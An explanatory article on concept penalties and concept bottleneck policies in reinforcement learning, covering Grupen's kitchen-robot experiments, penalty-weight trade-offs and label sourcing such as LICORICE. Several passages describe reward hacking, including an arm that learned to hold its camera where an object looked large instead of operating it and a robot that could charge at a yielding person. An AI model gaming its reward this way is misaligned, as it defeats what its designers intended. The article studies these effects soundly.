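# Penalising concept errors alongside task reward to keep an agent's representation accurate

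## Agents, proxy rewards and concepts

A concept penalty is an extra term in the training of an AI system that ties some of the system's internal values to things people can name. The idea comes from image classification, but it has a particular use in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score and can represent its surroundings in any form that earns points. Designers choose a few variables that people understand, such as the position of a teammate, have the system estimate them, and lower its score when the estimates are wrong. They hope this will let them inspect the system's decisions and correct them if necessary. Researchers have since tried related penalties on language models, using a probe (a small classifier that reads a concept from the network's internal activity) in place of the missing labels.

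### A robot in a kitchen

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a Cornell doctoral thesis (Grupen, 2023), uses a simulated kitchen, laid out as a grid, where a robot cooks tomato soup with one or more partners. The robot is the agent and the kitchen is its environment. The state is everything that is true of the kitchen at one moment. The robot observes only part of the state, namely its own position and orientation and the five-by-five window of cells around it. At each time step it takes one of eight actions, which let it wait, move, turn or interact with an object. To make and deliver a soup, the cooks put three tomatoes in the pot, cook them for twenty time steps, pour the soup into a dish and take it to the delivery point.

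A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. After each action the environment returns a reward, a single number. Grupen gives 20 for a delivered soup, 1 for a tomato placed in the pot, 1 for soup poured into a dish, and 0 for anything else. The agent's aim is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

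Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

The policy in such work is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a number from the numbers in the layer before it, using adjustable weights. The numbers in the middle layers make up the internal representation, the form into which the network converts an observation on the way to an action. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The robot acts for a while, the training program estimates how a small change in each weight would alter the expected return J, and it then moves all the weights φ a small step α in the direction that raises J:

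φ ← φ + α∇J(φ)

In practice this makes actions more probable when better returns followed them. After enough repetitions the robot cooks.

To cook well, the agent has to respond to where its teammate is, or the two will block each other. It also has to respond to whether the pot is full, or it will bring a fourth tomato when the pot needs a dish. If the pot is outside its window, the agent has to rely on memory or other clues.

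### Why reward does not settle what the units mean

The update rule contains no reference to pots. The return depends on what the robot does, so two networks that choose the same actions in the same situations get the same return, whatever goes on inside them. Suppose one unit holds 1 when the pot is full and 0 when it is not, and the next layer turns a 1 into "fetch a dish". If we swap the 1 and the 0 and adjust the weights that read the unit, every action stays the same. More generally, let h be the list of numbers in a layer and M any invertible matrix. A network that holds Mh instead of h, and whose next layer begins by undoing M, behaves identically, but the information that the pot is full can now be spread across dozens of units, none of which a person would recognise.

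The network may also lack the concept altogether. If the partner always turns away from the pot after dropping in the third tomato, a robot that relies on "partner has turned away" earns as much reward as one that relies on "pot is full" until it works with a new partner.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the problem outside reinforcement learning. A network receives images of two handwritten digits and is trained only on their sum. Nine pairs fit the label 10, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The training score adds up the probability that the network assigns to all the fitting pairs, so it does not change when probability moves from one fitting pair to another. The network could therefore answer (8, 2) for every pair that sums to 10 and still get the best possible score on the labels, despite having learned the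 wrong concepts. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The proposed remedy is to supply one labelled image of each digit, which resolves the ambiguity left by the sum.

In that example, the rule for getting from concepts to the answer is addition, which is fixed and known. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to models that must also learn the rule, as the kitchen robot must. The robot's early and late layers learn together, and they can arrive at any internal code that gets the soup delivered.

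*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks with identical behaviour can have very different representations. It compares two networks that draw exactly the same image of a skull, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and one from ordinary gradient training. In the gradient-trained network, the information that belongs to one idea is split into disconnected pieces and tangled up with pieces of other ideas. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that the pattern carries over to large models, but the networks they compare are toys that draw a single image.

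A theorem pulls the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must carry a predictive model of its environment in its policy. Their proof extracts the model by making the agent choose. Say the robot sometimes fumbles, and an outsider wants to know the probability P that a tomato ends up in the pot. The outsider sets a goal with two branches: turn left first and then succeed at most k times in a fixed run of attempts, or turn right first and then succeed more than k times. A competent robot opens with the turn that belongs to the likelier branch, and the value of k at which it switches gives P away. The error of this estimate is at most

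√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can string together and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best achievable. For an even chance, an agent that never falls short on goals of 51 steps fixes P to within 0.1. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random, which is not the robot's situation. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, at the price of a looser estimate for agents that randomise.

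So a capable agent must know something about its world, but the theorem doesn't show where in the network that knowledge sits or how it is encoded. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove the model exists without showing that the agent uses it to plan. They also show that an agent concerned only with the immediate outcome of its next action needs no such model. A robot trained on one soup recipe falls somewhere between these two kinds of agent, since it hasn't had to reach a wide range of goals. Its network may well contain information about the pot, but reward does not encourage it to develop a unit that means "the pot is full".

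### Proxy rewards and optimisation pressure

The training reward is also imperfect because it is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designers want. Nobody wants tomatoes in a pot for their own sake, but Grupen added the small rewards because a robot that explores at random almost never completes a soup, and so almost never receives the reward of 20. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. They count a reward as misspecified when r̃ ranks outcomes in a different order from r*. A proxy that is always three points too low has a gap everywhere but does no harm, because it leaves the order unchanged.

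The harm a bad ordering does depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly and for how long training pushes a model towards its objective. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) quantify this pressure in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their two methods, they train a policy on the reward plus a bonus for randomness with weight α. A large α keeps the policy close to random. As α shrinks to zero, the policy comes to maximise reward alone, and the pressure, which they define as e^(−α), rises to 1.

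Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, exam results track what students know until the stakes are high enough that some students cheat. Marks can then rise without any increase in knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that optimising an imperfect proxy first improves performance on the true objective and then, past some point, makes it worse. The law also applies to a concept penalty, which turns the error of an estimate into a target.

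### Concept bottleneck models

In this literature, a concept is a variable that people understand and can label. For the kitchen, Grupen lists each agent's position and orientation, whether an agent holds a tomato, a dish or soup, where the pot is, how far the soup has cooked, how many tomatoes the pot contains, and where the loose tomatoes and dishes are. The true concept, c, is the value given by the source of the training labels, so it is only as accurate as that source. The concept estimate, ĉ, is the agent's internal value for the same variable.

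The standard design for forcing a network to work through such estimates is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues popularised in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They revived an idea used in 2009 by systems for recognising faces and animals, which predicted attributes first and the answer second. Networks that went straight from pixels to answer soon overtook those systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues had medical uses in mind. A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee x-ray looks for bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and may want to know whether a model's grade would change if the spur turned out to be an artefact. A network that maps pixels directly to a grade has no separate estimate of the spur that the radiologist could change to find out.

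Their model has two parts. The concept part g maps an input x to estimates ĉ = g(x), one for each concept. The output part f maps those estimates to a prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). The prediction therefore depends on x only through the estimates. Training requires examples labelled with both the right answer y and the true concepts c, but the trained model needs only x.

Koh and colleagues set out three ways to train the two parts.

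| Scheme | What g learns from | What f learns from | Do errors on the task change ĉ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | True concepts, with the right answers | No |
| Sequential | True concepts, before f starts | The finished estimates, with the right answers | No |
| Joint | True concepts and right answers together | The current estimates, with the right answers | Yes |

Independent training keeps f closest to what people mean by the concepts, because f is trained only on their true values. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that this creates a mismatch, since f must then work with noisy values. The mismatch should be worse for a robot than for a classifier, because one wrong estimate leads to a wrong action, which leads to a situation that may be absent from f's training data. Sequential training removes the mismatch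 by training f on g's estimates, so f can learn, for instance, to put little weight on a concept that g estimates badly.

Joint training minimises the task error plus λ times the concept error. As λ approaches zero, the concept penalty vanishes and the model becomes an ordinary network. When λ is very large, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. At intermediate values, the task error can influence the concept estimates. This may improve predictions, but it also makes leakage more likely, meaning that an estimate carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

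In an agent, the network outputs an action instead of a prediction. Grupen calls this design a concept bottleneck policy. The network first estimates the concepts, then chooses its action from those estimates alone. He trains it jointly, replacing the task error with a reward-driven objective. Part of the appeal, according to Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, is that people can trace a poor decision to a wrong concept and correct that concept.

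An agent that acts only on its listed concepts cannot take into account anything the list omits. Raman and colleagues call a concept decision-relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse situations that call for different actions. The number of tomatoes in the pot is decision-relevant, because with two the agent should add another, and with three it should wait and fetch a dish. They also bound how much return a poor list can lose. Let ε be the largest difference in return from taking the same action in two situations that the concepts fail to tell apart. The best policy over those concepts then falls short of the best policy overall by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 20,000 times ε, so the guarantee is useful only when the list distinguishes nearly everything that affects an action's return.

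### Three separate questions

To check the estimate's accuracy, one compares ĉ with c in situations that were not used in training, measuring how many cells off the teammate's position is and how often the tomato count is right. Koh and colleagues warn that an estimate that relies on a quirk of the training situations will pass this check if the test situations share the quirk. For example, if the partner always turns away from a full pot, a network that uses the turn to infer that the pot is full will score well even if it is bad at detecting the pot's contents.

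An accurate concept estimate does not show that the policy uses it as the concept. A network can estimate the teammate's position perfectly on a side branch that has no effect on its actions, so changing the estimate would not change what the robot does. A bottleneck prevents this by making actions depend on the concept estimates alone, but the output part may still ignore a concept or use other information encoded in the same number. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) raised this doubt about jointly trained models in particular in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* The natural check is a concept intervention, such as changing the estimate to "pot full" and watching whether the robot goes for a dish. This changes the robot's estimate but not the pot, so it can show how the policy works but not how the environment behaves.

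A robot could pass both earlier checks and still behave badly because its reward is wrong. Grupen's reward, for example, doesn't penalise getting in a partner's way. Suppose the partner is a person who steps aside whenever the robot comes close. A robot that tracks this person to the exact cell, and uses the estimate as information about where they are, can learn to take the shortest path straight at them, because they will move and the soup will arrive sooner. A more accurate estimate of their position helps the robot do this.

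## The training objective, task loss plus concept penalty

An agent can learn to estimate concepts and act on them at the same time if its training loss adds a penalty for concept errors to the task loss. Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022) trained agents this way in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* and reported that the agents performed as well as standard ones. Grupen's thesis describes the method in detail and shows how much the result depends on the weight given to the concept error.

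### The combined loss

The two parts of Grupen's concept bottleneck policy are an estimator, which produces the estimates ĉ, and an action head, which turns them into a probability for each action. The training program also needs the true concepts c at every time step. Grupen assumes that the environment supplies them, as a simulator can. Training then lowers the sum

L = L_RL + λL_C

Here L_RL is the loss of whichever reinforcement learning algorithm the designer chooses. It falls as the expected return J rises, so gradient descent on L_RL serves the same purpose as gradient ascent on J. L_C is the concept penalty, and λ is its weight.

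The penalty is the sum of one error per concept. For a scalar concept, such as the partner's column on the grid, the error is (ĉ − c)², so an estimate that is one cell off adds 1 and one that is three cells off adds 9. For a binary concept, such as whether the partner is holding a dish, the error is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the estimator gave to the correct answer. This is 0.22 when p is 0.8, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The same formula works for a count, such as the number of tomatoes in the pot, with p as the probability given to the correct number.

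Because L_C is a plain sum, the units used for each concept affect how much it contributes to the penalty. If the designer numbers the columns of a ten-column kitchen from 0 to 9, a miss of one cell adds 1. If the designer first divides the column number by ten, the same miss adds 0.01, while the penalty for a wrong guess about the dish doesn't change. Longer concept lists also increase the penalty, and larger soup rewards can make it smaller relative to the task loss. The same penalty weight, such as 0.5, can therefore have a stronger or weaker effect depending on the setup, and there is little reason to expect a weight that works in one game to work in another.

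### One training step

For L_RL, Grupen uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and calls the version with the concept penalty ConceptPPO. At each step, one small network processes the robot's picture of its surroundings, and another processes its position and orientation. Two more layers combine the results, and a last layer converts them into concept estimates. In an invented example, the estimator puts the partner in column 4.6 when the partner is in column 4, and gives a probability of 0.8 that the partner is holding a dish, which is true. From these and the other estimates, the action head computes eight probabilities, and the program uses them to draw an action, such as "move left".

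The kitchen returns a reward, a new observation and the true concepts. The program stores c and ĉ along with the usual observations, actions and rewards. In Grupen's best-performing settings, it collects data in stretches of 16 time steps.

It then works out the advantage A of each action, which is how much better things went than the network had forecast for that situation. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable, within limits. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, the main part of the loss is the average of

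−min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising an action's probability by more than the fraction ε does not reduce the loss any further. L_RL also includes the network's forecast error and a small bonus for keeping the actions varied.

The two errors in the example are 0.6² = 0.36 and −ln 0.8 = 0.22. At λ = 0.1 they add 0.058 to the loss. What matters for learning is the slope of the loss, and for the column estimate this has two parts:

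∂L/∂ĉ = ∂L_RL/∂ĉ + 2λ(ĉ − c)

The second part is 2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, which by itself would move the estimate down towards 4. Suppose a higher estimate would make a well-rewarded action more likely, so that the first part is −0.3. The total is then −0.18, and the update moves the estimate up, further from the truth. With λ = 0.5, the second part would be 0.6 and the total +0.3, so the estimate would move down.

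The program passes this slope back through the layers of the estimator and adjusts their weights. It adjusts the action head using only the slope of L_RL, because the concept error doesn't depend on the action head.

### Why the concept error stays out of the reward

Another way to penalise bad estimates is to subtract the concept error from the reward. Grupen avoids this because, he says, the agent would learn to stay away from states where its concept error is high. PPO therefore computes its forecasts and advantages from the environment's rewards only, so an action never gets credit for an accurate estimate that follows it.

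The loss compares an estimate with its label in a situation that has already occurred, and corrects the estimator for that situation. A reward adds to the return, which the agent can raise by choosing where to go. When the pot is outside the robot's window, the robot has to guess how many tomatoes it contains. If the reward included the concept error, the robot could improve its score by standing beside the pot and watching it. Early in training this might be the best policy within reach, since a robot that acts at random hardly ever delivers a soup. The robot's concept accuracy would then be excellent, but only in the few situations it visits.

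A reward is also a poor way to train the estimator. PPO treats each reward as a fixed number that makes the preceding actions more or less probable. A low reward for "column 4.6" doesn't indicate whether the estimate should go up or down, but the gradient of the squared error does.

Keeping the penalty out of the reward removes an incentive, but the penalty can still affect behaviour. The action head uses the concept estimates as input, so changing the estimates can change the agent's actions and the states it visits. Grupen's maps of where the agents go differ between penalty weights.

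*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a concept error both as a penalty in the loss and as a bonus in the reward. The agent is a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. The concept is the outline of the object that the task concerns, such as the handle of a microwave door, and a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) produces the outlines used as labels. The policy has to reproduce the outline from its internal representation, and the error is a term in the loss, as in Grupen's method. *CDE* also adds this error to the reward, capped at 1 and multiplied by a constant, so the arm gets more reward in states where its estimate is bad. The error tends to be lower in states that the arm has visited before, so the bonus draws it towards unfamiliar views of the object.

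The experiments compared versions with and without the bonus on five simulated tasks that rarely give a reward. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Error in the loss only | Error in the loss and as a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 20 | 90 |
| Knob | 31 | 77 |
| Switch | 40 | 90 |
| Cabinet | 99 | 90 |
| Lift | 31 | 95 |
| Average | 44 | 88 |

The individual figures are rough, with standard errors of up to 24 points, but a doubling of the average is unlikely to be due to chance. The bonus helped on every task except the cabinet, which needs little interaction with the object. So the effect Grupen wanted to avoid is real, and Mao and colleagues used it. Including concept error in the reward steers the agent away from difficult states if it is a penalty and towards them if it is a bonus.

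Their experiments also include a concept-based reward that went wrong. One comparison agent received a bonus proportional to the number of pixels the object's outline filled in the camera image. It learned to hold the camera where the object looked large instead of operating the object.

### What a penalty weight buys

If the error belongs in the loss, the designer still has to choose λ. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from Grupen. Suppose that the task goes a little better when the estimate of the partner's column is too high, perhaps because the robot then keeps out of a crowded corner. Let d be the distortion, ĉ − c, and let the task loss fall by g for each unit of distortion. (This g is a number and has nothing to do with the concept part g of a bottleneck model.) The penalty for the distortion is λd², so the net benefit is

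gd − λd²

The slope of this expression is g − 2λd. It is zero at

d = g/(2λ)

which is the distortion that training would settle on. At that point the task gain is g²/(2λ), and the penalty takes back exactly half of it. With g = 0.3:

| λ | Best distortion, in cells | Task gain | Penalty | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
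| 5 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

At λ = 0.1, the robot minimises the combined loss by placing its partner a cell and a half from the true position. Doubling λ halves this error, but no finite λ removes it. The squared error is flat at its minimum, so a very small error adds almost nothing to the penalty but already lowers the task loss.

The calculation assumes that the gain is proportional to the distortion, however large it gets, that there is only one concept, that the estimator can produce any distortion, that training finds the optimum, and that the action head stays fixed. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the action head also learns in joint training. If the robot does better by treating its partner as one cell further to the right, the action head can make that adjustment itself, without any change to the estimate. The distortions most likely to survive are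 those that the action head can't replace, because they carry information that none of the concepts contains.

The result is different with log loss. Suppose the partner is holding a dish, the action head takes as input the probability p that the estimator assigns to this, and lowering p from 1 reduces the task loss by g(1 − p). The net benefit is then g(1 − p) + λ ln p. For λ below g, it is highest at p = λ/g. With g = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the best p is one third, so the robot would treat a dish in plain view as probably absent. With the same g and λ of 0.3 or more, the best p is 1 and distortion no longer reduces the total loss. A finite weight can be enough here because log loss has a nonzero slope at p = 1, but a larger task gain requires a larger weight. If g were 1, distortion would reduce the total loss at any λ below 1.

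Because the penalty λL_C is finite, training will distort the concept estimates whenever doing so lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty. A constraint would rule out this distortion regardless of the gain.

### Grupen's sweep of the penalty weight

To test the effect of raising λ, the weight on the concept penalty, Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values (0.01, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 2, 5 and 10) for 25 million steps. The games came from Melting Pot, a suite of simulated worlds for testing how several agents behave together. Besides several layouts of the kitchen, he used *Clean Up*, where fruit grows only if somebody cleans the river, and *Capture the Flag*, where two teams of two raid each other's base. He measured the average total reward over 100 test runs, repeated with five random seeds.

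ConceptPPO earned as much reward as ordinary PPO up to λ = 0.5, but its reward fell above 0.75. From λ = 5, the reward collapsed to zero in every layout except the basic kitchen, the easiest one, where each cook has a full set of ingredients and tools. In the "impassable" kitchen, where a counter divides the room and the cooks have to hand things across it, they made no progress at λ = 10.

The result for small λ is encouraging, but the comparison tests only the concept loss. Grupen's ordinary PPO agent has the same architecture as the ConceptPPO agent and lacks only that loss, so its information also passes through the same narrow layer. The match shows that tying the layer's units to labels didn't reduce reward, but it doesn't show how the narrow layer itself affects reward compared with a network that has none. Grupen also takes the match as evidence that the list of concepts was sufficient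 for the games. That inference is weaker, because at low λ the penalty for distorting the concept estimates is small, and the units may carry useful information that isn't on the list. When he replaced the estimates with the true values in *Clean Up*, the reward dropped slightly, so the units did carry a little of this extra information.

Grupen explains the collapse through the gradients. Each update follows ∇L_RL + λ∇L_C, so when λ is large the second term dominates and the weights move almost entirely in the direction that improves the estimates. This explanation is clearly right for the estimator, but the action head receives no concept gradient, so a larger λ shouldn't directly outweigh its task gradient. The action head could in principle keep learning to cook from increasingly accurate estimates. Koh and colleagues describe this as the limit of joint training for large λ, and in the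 basic kitchen Grupen got comparable rewards after blocking the task gradient from the estimator.

The size of the step is probably also part of the explanation. Grupen's best settings include a gradient norm of 0.5, which in PPO is normally a cap. If the gradient for all the weights together is longer than 0.5, the program scales it down to that length. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the task gradient has length 0.3 and the concept gradient has length 1, at right angles to it. At λ = 0.1 the total length is √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32, which is under the cap, so the task part stays at 0.3. At λ = 5 the total is √(0.3² + 5²) = 5.01, so the program divides everything by ten. The task part shrinks to 0.03, in the action head as well as in the estimator, and the policy learns to cook at a tenth of the speed. A perfect estimator would avoid this because its concept gradient would be zero,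 but a robot with a five-by-five window will always have to guess at some of the concepts.

The sweep is consistent with this account but doesn't establish it. The concept list may also have been too short for the harder layouts, in which case a high λ would have removed extra information that the policies needed. Blocking the task gradient in those layouts could help distinguish the two explanations, because it prevents reward from shaping the estimates without increasing the concept gradient.

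Grupen acknowledges that adding the two losses complicates training. He recommends first training agents without the bottleneck, to learn what reward to expect, and then looking for a λ that gives accurate concepts with little loss of reward. The sweep plots reward against λ, so it doesn't show how much each increase in λ improves concept accuracy. The two aims conflict because the values of λ that are safe for reward are also those that penalise distortion least. A designer who looks only at reward would have no reason to prefer a λ of 0.5 to one of 0.01.

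### Penalties on a world model

In Grupen's design, the concept penalty competes directly with reward. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, applies the penalty to a different part of the agent. He builds on Dreamer, which first learns a world model (a network that predicts what will happen next) and then trains its policy on sequences the model generates. The world model compresses its observations into a list of numbers called the latent state. Balloch adds a concept layer after this state, so that both the predictions and the policy must work from the concepts. He calls the result a concept bottleneck world model.

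Each concept in this layer is a vector, which can hold more than a single number. The network produces one vector for "the mug is there" and one for "the mug is not there", estimates the probability that the mug is there, and passes on the average of the two vectors weighted by that probability. A further vector, a residual channel, carries whatever the concepts leave out. The training loss is

L = L_task + β_con·L_con + β_orth·L_orth

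L_task measures the model's errors in predicting images, rewards and the end of an episode, and includes a term that keeps its imagined states close to the states it infers from real images. L_con is a log loss on the concept probabilities, and its weight β_con corresponds to λ. L_orth grows with the overlap between each concept's vector and the residual vector, which discourages the residual channel from duplicating the concepts. Distorting a concept now helps only if it improves the predictions, because the policy is trained separately.

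Balloch tested the design on a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and places them elsewhere. Most of the concepts indicate whether a given object is in the scene. He first trained the world model on recordings of 90 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each, supplemented by recordings of random movements. On held-out recordings, the concept estimates were right 91.9% of the time on average, even though many of the objects were small or partly hidden. He had chosen the loss weights partly to keep this figure above 80%. However, a model that always answered "absent" would also score highly on objects that appear in only a few tasks, so the average is weaker evidence than it seems that the model detects those objects well.

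Balloch was mainly interested in what happens when the task changes. An ordinary network that adapts to a new object may overwrite what it had learned about the others, because it uses the same weights for all of them. He compared his model with two versions of the same architecture that had no concept labels, one with the overlap term and one without. When only the starting position of the arm or the object changed, all three adapted about equally well. When the arm had to grasp a different object, or when an obstacle was added to or removed from its path, the model with labelled concepts adapted better. Its concepts that mattered to the new task also changed more than the rest.

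This pattern makes sense because the labels covered which objects were present but not where they were. However, the labelled model had another advantage, since it kept receiving concept labels while it adapted and the comparison models never had any. Balloch argues that the labels helped because the rest of the model had to use the labelled concepts, and that an extra output trained on the same labels would not have improved adaptation. None of his comparison models has such an output, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of the extra information.

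### Bottlenecks without a concept penalty

Some recent systems have a concept bottleneck but no term in the loss that ties it to labels. Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present one called CMQ, for teams that share a single reward. Each agent learns a value function Q_i, which forecasts the return for each action it might take. During training, a further network combines these into a value Q_tot for the team, and this is where CMQ has its concepts. For each concept k, the network computes two mixtures of the agents' values, Q_k⁺ for when the concept is active and Q_k⁻ for when it is not, and blends them according to the estimated probability p_k that it is active. The team's value is a weighted sum of the blends plus a term f(s) that depends only on the state s:

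Q_tot = Σ α_k [ p_k Q_k⁺ + (1 − p_k) Q_k⁻ ] + f(s)

The weights α_k also depend on the state. They indicate how much each concept contributes to the team's value in that state. Ge and colleagues use them to explain which agents deserve credit.

Ge and colleagues use the loss (y − Q_tot)², where y is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. No term compares p_k with a true concept, so λ is zero in the notation of Grupen's objective. The abstract describes each concept as a "supervised vector", which suggests labels, but the paper says that the structure found in the trained concepts emerged without supervision.

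In battles from the video game *StarCraft II*, with five random seeds, CMQ raised the average win rate on the hardest maps by nearly 20% over the best earlier methods, although it didn't beat all of them on one of those maps, 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Using more concepts improved the results slightly. These results support the architecture as a way of combining values, but they have little bearing on whether the 16 concepts correspond to anything a person would recognise. To interpret the concepts, Ge and colleagues picked an active one at random and compared the agents' contributions with events in the battle. One agent's contribution was high early on, when it was probably under attack, and strongly negative once it had been eliminated. They interpreted only this one concept, after the fact, and its meaning could differ in the next training run.

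The missing labels also affect what a person can correct. Ge and colleagues describe an expert who knows that a concept is active, sees that CMQ gives it a probability of 0.1 and sets it to 1. The expert can only do this if they know what the concept is. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that meets this condition, because a domain expert supplies the concepts and the model must predict them before it acts. Correction in CMQ is also limited because changing a concept after training alters the estimate of the team's value but not the agents' choices. The agents choose actions from their own value functions, and the combining network is used only to train them.

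*Escaping Local Views* replaces the missing labels with a different requirement. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) also deals with teams whose members each see only part of the world. It trains a network to reconstruct the full state S from a compressed code Z, which the network computes from the concepts C alone. Since Z can't contain anything about S that C lacks,

I(S; C) ≥ I(S; Z) ≥ H(S) + E[ log p(s | z) ]

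where I is the mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and H(S) is the uncertainty about the state to begin with. The last term rises as the reconstruction improves, so better reconstruction guarantees that the concepts contain more information about the world.

A reconstruction loss doesn't determine which unit holds which piece of information. The network can mix the concepts across units and have the next layer separate them, as the kitchen robot's network could under reward alone, without making the reconstruction worse. The penalty L_C reduces this freedom because it compares each unit with a particular label.

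## Where the true concept values come from

A concept penalty pulls each estimate towards its label, even when the label is wrong. Grupen could take labels from the simulator. Most real tasks have no simulator, so people or other models have to supply the labels, and the kinds of errors in them depend on the source.

### Labels from a simulator

A simulated kitchen records where each cook stands and how many tomatoes are in the pot, because it uses those numbers to compute the next step. Copying them into the training data takes almost no effort and gives the agent an exact label at every time step. Getting labels isn't always this easy, even in games. For the Atari game *Boxing*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025) note in *LICORICE* that the labels come from a tool that reverse-engineers the boxers' positions from the game's memory, with small errors.

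A car on a real road has no such memory to read. Somebody would have to label what it sees, and the standard method needs a label at every step of training. When Ye and colleagues ran the method from *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* on five simple games, it used between 1 million and 15 million labels per game. At one label a second, a person would need 46 days without a break to provide 4 million labels.

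### How LICORICE spends a small budget

Labelling a few hundred situations at the start and training the estimator only on those saves effort, but it can leave out situations that matter later, because an untrained agent sees very little of the task. A kitchen robot that moves at random hardly ever gets three tomatoes into the pot, so 300 labelled situations from its first attempts might not include a single full pot. Once the robot has learned to cook, it meets full pots all the time, and the early labels, though still correct, may not cover them.

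LICORICE therefore divides its label budget over several rounds and collects each round's labels on-policy, from situations that the current policy reaches. In the game *DoorKey*, for instance, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square, and LICORICE has a budget of 300 labels, split into two rounds of 150. Each round goes as follows.

1. The current policy plays the game. The program keeps each situation with a probability of 0.1, because consecutive frames are nearly identical, and stops when it has 1,500 unlabelled candidates.
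2. It trains five separate concept networks on the labels gathered so far and runs them on the candidates.
3. It requests labels for the 20 candidates on which the networks disagree most, retrains the networks and repeats this until it has spent the round's 150 labels.
4. It trains the agent's own estimator on all the labels from this round and earlier ones.
5. It freezes the estimator and trains the action head with PPO. The improved policy then collects the candidates for the next round.

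For concepts with a fixed set of values, the disagreement is 1 minus the share of networks that give the most common answer. If three of the five networks answer "open" and two answer "closed", the disagreement is 0.4. For continuous concepts, LICORICE uses the variance of the five estimates.

LICORICE has no combined loss because it freezes the estimator in step 5. Reward affects which situations get labels, but it doesn't train the estimator. In the two Atari games, LICORICE also trains a new action head at the end, because the old one may have learned poor behaviour while the estimates were still inaccurate. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one so that it doesn't reach situations that have no labels.

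### Results by label budget

The table gives the reward as a percentage of PPO's reward with direct access to the true concepts. In *PixelCartPole* the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in *DynamicObstacles* it crosses a small grid while avoiding moving balls. The concept error is the share of wrong values, except in *PixelCartPole*, where it is the mean squared error. The last column shows the reward when the labels came from GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024.

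| Game | Labels | Reward, simulator labels | Concept error, simulator labels | Reward, GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PixelCartPole* | 300 | 28 | 0.15 | 6 |
| | 400 | 77 | 0.05 | 7 |
| | 500 | 100 | 0.02 | 6 |
| *DoorKey* | 100 | 77 | 0.26 | 71 |
| | 200 | 93 | 0.09 | 74 |
| | 300 | 99 | 0.05 | 83 |
| *DynamicObstacles* | 100 | 96 | 0.04 | 27 |
| | 200 | 98 | 0.01 | 93 |
| | 300 | 99 | 0.00 | 88 |
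| *Boxing* | 1,000 | 94 | 0.11 | 34 |
| | 2,000 | 98 | 0.10 | 23 |
| | 3,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 22 |
| *Pong* | 1,000 | 99 | 0.65 | 0 |
| | 3,000 | 100 | 0.43 | 0 |
| | 5,000 | 100 | 0.24 | 13 |

With simulator labels, LICORICE matched the reward of the method that labels every step, using between 1/13,000 and 1/2,000 of the labels. Ye and colleagues describe this condition as perfect human annotation, but no people took part. They chose the number of rounds for each label budget based on the final reward and concept error, and someone without a simulator would need extra labels to do the same.

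*Pong* is unusual because the agent, with 1,000 labels, earned 99% of the maximum reward although 65% of its concept values were wrong. The error rate is high partly because the test is strict. Each concept has between 88 and 704 possible values, and a near miss counts as an error. The action head was also trained on the estimated values, so it could adjust to their mistakes. Either way, a designer could not have told from the reward that the concepts needed more labels.

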